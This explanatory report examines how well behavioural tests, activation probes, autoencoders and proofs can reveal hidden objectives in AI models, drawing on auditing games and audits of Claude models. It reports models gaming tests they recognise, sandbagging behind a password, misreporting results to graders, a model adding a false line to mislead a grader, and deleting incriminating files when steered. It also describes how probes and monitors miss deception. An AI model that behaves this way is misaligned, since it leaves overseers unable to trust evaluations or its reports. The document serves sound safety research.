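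All these rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without a large sample of models known to be deceptive. Researchers can estimate them on models they trained to deceive, but models that became deceptive by accident may be different.

### How two leading teams changed course

By mid-2025 Nanda already doubted that AI models could be completely explained. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

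Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its turn to "pragmatic interpretability" that December. It had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and he says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of that year. The team had been improving the autoencoders' reconstruction scores without knowing whether this made the autoencoders more useful. When it tried them on practical tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

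Nanda, Engels and colleagues now start from a safety goal, such as making future models believe they are not being tested, and choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. They say a proxy task is good only if success at it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal. They still allow curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit, and aim to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything they can test.

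Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests where earlier models had shown some, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers built a steering direction from the difference between its activations on prompts describing a scenario as fictional and on prompts describing it as real. When they steered the model away from test awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Henry adds that most settings gave between 0 and 5%, that random directions had no such effect, and that the previous model's rate had been about 11%. The final evidence was still behavioural, but the researchers needed access to the activations to run a more informative test.

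Some readers saw the change as a retreat. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on understanding intelligence deeply enough to solve the problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more narrowly that when interpretability has to compete with black-box methods on practical tasks, the research that scores well survives, and this may not be the research that produces understanding. On this view, natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

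Cammarata is more hopeful about full explanation and believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If so, Nanda may be too pessimistic about how reliable internal evidence can become. But Henry points out that Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits and that Cammarata's only example from a trillion-weight model is a hand-picked part of that model.

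Anthropic's team announced its own move towards near-term safety work in December 2026, for somewhat different reasons from DeepMind's. The DeepMind team had been disappointed by ambitious methods for studying model internals, whereas Lindsey puts more weight on the declining value of outputs and written reasoning as evidence. Anthropic also needs to explain its models' real misconduct to the public. Its existing activation monitors fit Nanda's idea of a portfolio because the team doesn't rely on them as the main defence.

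Anthropic's auditors had similarly combined methods when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the autoencoders' descriptions can be false, the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

Developers don't yet know how much protection such combinations give. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring says that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are "poorly understood", and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Layers that depend on the same signal, such as written reasoning, could all become less reliable if that signal weakens.

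## Can tests show that a hidden property is absent?

Combining several checks helps only if at least one provides evidence about the property in question, and such evidence is hardest to get when the claim is that the property is absent. Testers usually support a claim such as "this model never sabotages its user's work" by running many tests and finding no failures. They can then easily calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails.

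### The most that a clean record can prove

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all inputs, and testers pick *n* inputs independently and at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

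*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most 0.03% of the time. This limit is three divided by the number of tests, which is known as the rule of three. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to 0.0003 × 100,000,000 = 30,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't distinguish zero from 30,000. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of real use.

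The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. The 10,000 tests might be 500 requests in 20 wordings each. If the model treats all wordings of a request alike, they count as only 500 tests, and the limit rises to 0.6%, or 600,000 failures a day. Stanovsky and colleagues found that wording does change some safety scores, so the right limit would probably fall between the original one and 0.6%.

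The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice half, the limit doubles. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes nearly missing some failures while testing whether Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on tasks that gave it the chance. An automated grader had flagged several attempts, but the model's account of them made the grader look wrong until closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used.

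Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. The bank could have fixed its sample by adding low earners from Northgate. A test set is much harder to fix when the model behaves differently because it is being tested.

### When the model recognises a test

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and never fails those, but fails the others as often as it fails in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − *r*)*p*, and a clean record shows only that:

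*p* ≤ 3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*)

With 10,000 clean tests and 100 million uses a day, the limit changes as follows.

| Share of tests recognised | Failures a day that remain possible |
|---|---|
| None | 30,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 |
| 90% | 300,000 |
| 99% | 3 million |
| All | No limit |

More tests would help as long as the model fails to recognise some of them, but testers don't know how many it recognises. They can count how often its outputs mention being tested, but it may recognise other tests without any mention in its outputs.

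Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misjudged what the test was for. In a separate experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

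A model can therefore look worse in tests than it is, and a regulator who assumed that awareness always improves the results would be wrong about these six models. But other models do behave better. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Its result may also fit the OpenAI result, because the added sentence hints at what the test measures.

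The most direct way to measure the problem is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two, but a developer can do this only after people have begun using the model, and only for failures it can recognise in the records of that use.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the audit that Nanda, Engels and colleagues use as their main example, Anthropic tried to measure the effect before release by altering the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model called out or refused a suspicious scenario in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version and found that the model mentioned being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus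 4.1. But when the institute asked the model to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 may only have mentioned its suspicions more often, and earlier models may have recognised tests but responded as if the scenarios were real.

To study awareness that the model doesn't mention, Anthropic's researchers chose 14 directions in its activations that might represent it. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of opposite prompts, including the fictional and real scenarios already mentioned. The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time and repeated the tests.

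The main set consisted of 100 honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong in secret. In one, the model could delete audit files showing that it had taken payments from suppliers it recommended.

| Test set | How often the unaltered model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
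| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots, but not every suppression made it misbehave. In the automated audits, the model with directions suppressed mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue bad goals of its own. For comparison, the older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without steering.

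Steering may have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. As the main control, the researchers steered along ten random features at the same strength, which showed that strong steering in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the misbehaviour. This control is weaker for the four directions taken from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not adjust those to the same strength as the features. The same kind of steering also left misbehaviour at zero in the financial-crime scenarios, so it doesn't make the model misbehave everywhere.

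These controls leave other explanations open. Steering might have damaged the model's reasoning in a way that steering with random features did not. The researchers discarded garbled transcripts, but in one published example the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for models that misbehave without steering. A direction might also combine test awareness with ethical caution. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out. A model that no longer notices "fake or suspicious content" may also just be easier to fool. In real use, the unaltered model would still notice that an instruction was suspicious.

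The researchers therefore looked for the same relationship without steering. They ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot and measured how active four of the features were. In runs where the model didn't mention a test, the features predicted whether it would behave well, but only slightly better than chance. This makes it more likely that unspoken awareness affects behaviour in ordinary testing, though it accounts for only a small part of the variation.

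The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. By the rule of three, the original result of 0 failures in 100 honeypots was already compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% on similar scenarios. Eight failures in 100 are compatible with a rate between about 3.5% and 15%, and 8–9% was the highest result from 14 attempts. The experiment therefore cannot show that the suppressed model behaves better in honeypots than Sonnet 4, whose rate was 11%, although the sabotage results suggest a real improvement. The 8% figure also does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves for customers, who rarely put it in such situations.

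Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. It added that this need not involve deception, since noticing a test might remind a model of its principles. It still judged the model generally safe, partly because early versions behaved much the same in pilot use as in tests and the model never mentioned a test in many less obvious scenarios. The internal evidence was useful mainly for showing that a score of zero was less reassuring than it looked. It did not show that the model lacked a hidden objective, and Anthropic says that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough.

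*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes similar experiments on several open-weight reasoning models. Steering test awareness changed how safely the models behaved, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Testers therefore can't use the effect measured in one model to correct another's results.

### Awareness in late 2026

Larger models seem to distinguish tests from real use more clearly. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues fitted probes for test awareness to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. The signal grew with model size according to a power law.

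Recent models from several developers also show signs of recognising tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its activations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. In June 2026, Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier and were now close to American ones. In December, OpenAI said that its newer models can often recognise tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and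 adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

The most detailed figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated audit, and a judge scored how much test awareness had influenced the model on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link that awareness to a particular choice.

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
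|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from the model's system card, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, where cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits would be too optimistic if awareness made the model more careful in 43% of them, but they could be too pessimistic if it made the model refuse harmless tasks that looked like traps. A regulator who knows only the 43% figure therefore cannot tell how to correct the results.

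Newer models' written reasoning also reveals less than that of older models, so people who read it are more likely to miss evaluation awareness that affects behaviour. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic found such a case when it looked inside an earlier Mythos model, which had recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that awareness may be more common than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its safety case. When METR, an outside reviewer, assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, it rated its agreement "Uncertain", with evaluation awareness as its main concern.

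### What a clean probe reading adds

If a model can behave well whenever it is tested, passing a test may not change the probability that it has a hidden objective. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, so the probability for a given model is 10%. If all 1,000 pass a behavioural test, including the 100 with a hidden objective, then by Bayes' rule the probability for a model that passed is still 10%.

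Suppose investigators also have a probe for hidden objectives. Its sensitivity is the share of models with a hidden objective that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest models that it flags. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, 891 of the 900 honest models get a clean reading.

| Result | Models with a hidden objective | Honest models | Probability of a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
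| Passes a test that every model passes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Clean reading, sensitivity 95% | 5 | 891 | 0.6% |
| Clean reading, sensitivity 50% | 50 | 891 | 5% |

In general, if π is the probability before the check, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

probability after a clean reading = π(1 − *s*) / (π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*))

In this example, the probe needs a sensitivity above 91% for an unflagged model to have less than a 1% chance of having a hidden objective. Sensitivity matters much less when the probe flags a model. At 95% sensitivity, it flags 95 models with a hidden objective and 9 honest ones, so a flagged model has a 91% chance of having one. At 50%, the chance is still 85%. A mediocre probe can therefore give investigators good reason to suspect a model it flags, even though a negative result is only weak evidence that a model is honest. This supports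 Nanda's position, which is more hopeful about using internal methods to find misalignment than to rule it out.

The example understates what behavioural tests can show, because it assumes perfect concealment. If a model with a hidden objective had a one-in-ten chance of revealing it in each test, independently of the others, passing 20 tests would reduce the probability that a model has such an objective from 10% to about 1.3%. But the results may not be independent, because a model that recognises the general style of the tests may conceal its objective in all 20.

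The example is also too favourable to the probe, because nobody knows a probe's real sensitivity on an unseen model. Suppose a probe catches all 20 models that researchers trained to have hidden objectives. The rule of three applies here too, and its more exact form for small samples shows that the probe could still miss up to 14% of similar models. If the probe then found nothing in a new model, the probability that the model had a hidden objective could be as high as 1.5%, nearly three times the figure for 95% sensitivity. The probability is perhaps higher still for hidden objectives that arose by accident.

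### Proofs that cover every input

Tests and probes both generalise from examples, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input. The bank's income model is simple enough for such a proof. Its score is 2 × the income number, and the postcode number has a weight of zero, so postcode cannot affect any decision, including those about applicants nobody tested. If the bank had instead switched the postcode on 1,000 random applications and seen no change, postcode could still have affected up to 0.3% of decisions.

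For most networks, nobody can tell from a single weight whether a hidden property is absent. A proof can always check every possible input, but there are usually too many. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a network works could shorten the proof. They trained very small, one-layer transformers to pick out the largest of *K* numbers.

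Suppose a network's task is to find the largest of four numbers between 1 and 64. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. If researchers have worked out that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output, they can check those two steps separately. In a simplified version, they would calculate how strongly the network attends to each number when each other number comes last, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 values. Another 4,096 values describe what the network outputs when it attends to each number. If the largest number always gets the most attention and the highest output score, both by a wide enough margin, these roughly 8,000 values prove that the network is right on all 16.8 million inputs.

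The method turns the explanation into a program, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls a verifier. It takes the network's weights θ and the explanation *E*, and calculates an accuracy *b* that the network is certain to reach:

*V*(θ, *E*) = *b*, where the network's true accuracy is at least *b*

Because the verifier works from the actual weights, a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. If the network is 99% accurate but the verifier can guarantee only 40% accuracy, the explanation has missed something important. Gross and colleagues could therefore use the strength of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation was. The readable descriptions from natural language autoencoders lack this check. Gross and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs.

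Gross and colleagues also identified the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and the proof has to assume that the unexplained remainder does as much harm as possible. Suppose the right answer wins by a margin of 1, and 12 unexplained parts could each reduce that margin by up to 0.1. In practice their effects would mostly cancel out, but in the worst case they add up to 1.2, so the proof fails. A large network has far more such parts. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for guarantees about typical errors, which would lose some of the certainty that made a proof attractive.

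*Evaluating Explanations* presents the method as a way to evaluate any causal explanation of how a network works, and cites two later works on it, by Wu and others in 2024 and by Jaburi and others in 2025. But a guarantee needs a precise definition of success and a known distribution of inputs. Both are easy to specify when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. For a language model, nobody can list the situations people will put it in or write a formula that is true exactly when the model has no hidden objective. Researchers would have to break that claim into narrower ones, such as "this component never affects the loan decision", before they could prove any of it.

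## Does looking inside find what tests miss?

Neither tests nor probes can yet prove that a large model has no hidden objective, but one may still find more flaws than the other. Researchers can check this only on models whose flaws somebody already knows, so much of the evidence comes from auditing games. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The comparison is fair only if the investigators with internal tools have no other advantage, and few of the experiments meet that condition.

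### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and others ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, even when it could predict that users would prefer something else. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research papers, the model first learned from invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than just 47 separate habits.

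Four teams then investigated the model. Two used sparse autoencoders, quickly found features related to the biases of reward models, and worked out the objective. A third team had no sparse autoencoder but succeeded by prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The text it wrote imitated a private scratchpad containing notes on what the model should not mention. The fourth team had only the interface that paying customers use, and it failed.

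The game doesn't show whether white-box access, the training data or freer sampling would have made the difference for the one team that failed. That team had only black-box access, which people who favour white-box audits can cite, but it also lacked the training data that all three successful teams had, and it could not sample from the model as freely as the third team. It was also the only team with ordinary access, and another might have succeeded.

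The sparse autoencoders' success also depended on their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a follow-up by Bricken and others, in which AI agents replaced the human teams. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. An autoencoder trained on the model's data may work partly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

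After the game, the researchers compared eight techniques with the answer already known. Searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best, though a keyword search was useful only to someone who knew what to look for. Some black-box techniques also looked promising, including one in which investigators had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model can draw on the same information in that role, but it has learned to withhold it only when writing as the assistant.

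### The same game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same hidden objective to test natural language autoencoders. Their investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original game. The agent could always talk to the target model. In some conditions it could also use a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. The researchers trained both autoencoders on generic text that did not include the invented documents. To win, the agent had to show that the target model knew its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models.

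Anthropic reports that agents with access to a natural language autoencoder but not to training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations in which this appeared as a known bias of reward models.

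When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, the natural language autoencoder added nothing because searching already worked well. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly looked there. The autoencoder did help these agents.

This experiment is good evidence that an internal tool can find what conversation alone usually misses. However, the researchers placed the tool at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned individual habits but never the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The definition of a win also favours a tool that describes what a model represents. The tool did not significantly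 increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

A success rate of 13% is also low for an audit. If ten agents investigated independently, the chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%, but someone would still have to work out which report to believe.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single hidden objective is a poor basis for ranking tools, because a tool may happen to suit it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each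 set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with a helper model | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Behavioural | 51.6% |
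| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | Behavioural | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated audit | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts and collects the answers. All the internal tools did worse overall than the three behavioural techniques that used it. Steering models towards honesty made results worse, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

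Internal tools did help with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, agents with internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that could only converse. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

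Two cases show how much the ranking of methods depends on the behaviour. With one version of a model that is sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. It found it in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations, but in 15 with either prefilling or text completion with a helper. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. But when that model wrote the user's turns, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

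Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools in their current state, and better engineering could change the ranking, so their results do not show that behavioural evidence is better in general. The techniques that did best had help from a second model, and without it they were no better than plain conversation. Most of the internal tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the behaviour at all.

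The agents' "black-box" techniques also need more access than a chat window provides. The team that failed in 2025 had only the ordinary interface, whereas these agents could write the start of the model's answer or have it continue raw text. A developer could give auditors this access without revealing weights or activations, and the results suggest it would help a lot.

### Models that hide what they can do

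A model sandbags when it deliberately scores worse than it could. If it sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities, a regulator may allow its release with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partner organisations. A red team prepared five models, training two of them to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a kind of password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them strange habits that might look suspicious.

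A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and fitting deception probes. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
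| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it even recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. It was surest about Yew, which was the trusted model it already had for comparison, plus layers that did nothing. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for a sandbagger, but the mistakes were still serious.

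The probes had supported the right conclusion about Cedar. Their deception scores were clearly raised on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team could not be sure what they were detecting. It relied mainly on prompting instead, which led it to the wrong conclusion.

The blue team changed its mind about Cedar after training the model on a single correct answer to a test question greatly raised its scores. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking task by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it. The method isn't conclusive, because it also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on a science test. This training was the most successful method in the game, and it needed white-box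 access, but the evidence it produced was behavioural.

The rules gave internal methods one advantage, because they allowed the red team to train its models to defeat the kinds of output check it expected but not detectors that read activations. With so few models and only one blue team, the game cannot give reliable detection rates for any method.

### Deception probes and their false alarms

The blue team had followed a method that Goldowsky-Dill and others published in 2025. They fitted linear probes to Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on situations in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers measured that 1% on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so the bank can't tell from it how often a probe would flag an honest answer about, say, why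 an applicant should buy insurance.

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most alarms could be false when deception is rare. If the bank's agent gives 10,000 answers a day and 10 are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of the deceptive answers would flag 9 or 10 of them, along with about 100 honest ones. Only about one alarm in 12 would be right.

In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers trying to replicate the probes could match the published performance only by copying an apparent mismatch between the original paper and its code. According to the original paper, each response gets the average score of its tokens, and the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless responses score above it. The code sets the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens score above it. Scores for single tokens vary more than averages do, so the two thresholds can be quite different. *Did you lie?* also warns that choosing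 a threshold is unstable, because a small change, such as reading a different layer, can greatly change the share of lies a probe catches.

A later experiment shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, such as an agent reporting results it never obtained. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, so it nearly always gave a deceptive record a higher score than an honest one. But when the threshold was set to give a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns in the conversation, the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive records, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A regulator who saw only the AUROC would expect it to catch far more.

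It is also doubtful whether this result counts as internal evidence about the model that deceived. Gemini produced the records, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed them. Anyone with Gemini's outputs could do the same. The probe is a way of analysing text, and it would miss a lie that left no trace there.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) makes the fairest comparison between probes and monitors that read outputs, because it holds both to the same false-alarm rate. The researchers had agents commit sabotage and, once it began, counted how many of the later steps each method flagged. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more steps than a separate monitor model (Kimi K3), the agent monitoring itself, or the agent's own report. Picking the best of several probes for each agent gives probes some advantage. By AUROC,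 the methods were closer, and probes were ahead for two of the three largest models.

Model size also matters. In *Telling FIBS*, every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. *Did you lie?* tested a probe based on asking the model afterwards whether it had lied. The probe's average accuracy across lies and honest answers, weighted equally, was 68% for a model with 4 billion weights and 93% for a newer one with 27 billion. Guessing would give 50%. Probes may therefore be more useful on the large models that worry regulators most, though these tests used deception that researchers had arranged or could identify.

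### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders mainly to generate hypotheses, which they tested in other ways.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English question in Russian or another language. The outputs revealed the problem but not its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. They suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. When they searched the training data, they found such examples, so they could independently confirm the cause that the internal evidence had suggested.

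In another case, the model ignored a tool's result. The researchers asked it to use a program to do a sum whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the program to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer before using the tool. Deception appeared in them only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method, which traces the influence of features, also showed the model relying more on its own earlier answer than on the tool. Behavioural testing had found the problem, and the internal evidence pointed to a less alarming explanation.

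The audit also measured how often the model seemed to recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. Researchers can't check these figures against what the model represents, so they altered the situation to see whether the figures would change as expected. The signs generally became less frequent when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic, and more frequent when they steered the model towards test awareness.

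The exact percentages mean little by themselves, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description mentioned a test. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, this method found less awareness than the model openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might work, though a deceptive model could lie. They did not show that their method works better than asking.

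Internal evidence from this audit changed the explanation of two faults and gave Anthropic a reason to trust some good test results less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not say that the evidence changed the decision to release the model.

### Explaining misconduct after the event

When a model has done something wrong, its actions are usually on record, and the open question is why it took them. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that run a series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. A careful reader could have found the contradiction in the script. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it saw the line as a way to mislead the grader, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

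Anthropic faced the same question in 2026 when it investigated the cyberattacks by its models that Lindsey mentions, and the answer could affect the remedy. The developer might need to change how it runs tests if a model attacked a company's server because it thought the server was part of an exercise, but the problem would lie in the model if the model knew the server was real. Investigators can confirm from logs that the attack happened, but they may not be able to tell why if the model's written reasoning is incomplete. It is hard to say how well internal tools can distinguish between the two explanations, because investigators have no independent record of the model's motive to check the results against.

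### Knowledge that "unlearning" leaves behind

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through further training, a process called unlearning. They usually check the result by asking the model questions about the topic. If it used to answer most of them correctly and now does no better than chance, the knowledge appears to be gone.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this on publicly available models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the methods they examined seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the details. The test has 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The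 researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

That part of the evidence is behavioural, because the probability a model gives an answer is an output, although an outsider might need grey-box access to see it. Other behavioural tests have also found hidden knowledge. In 2024 Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its original level. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, reports that Microsoft researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information by changing the questions and choosing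 prompts strategically. They succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

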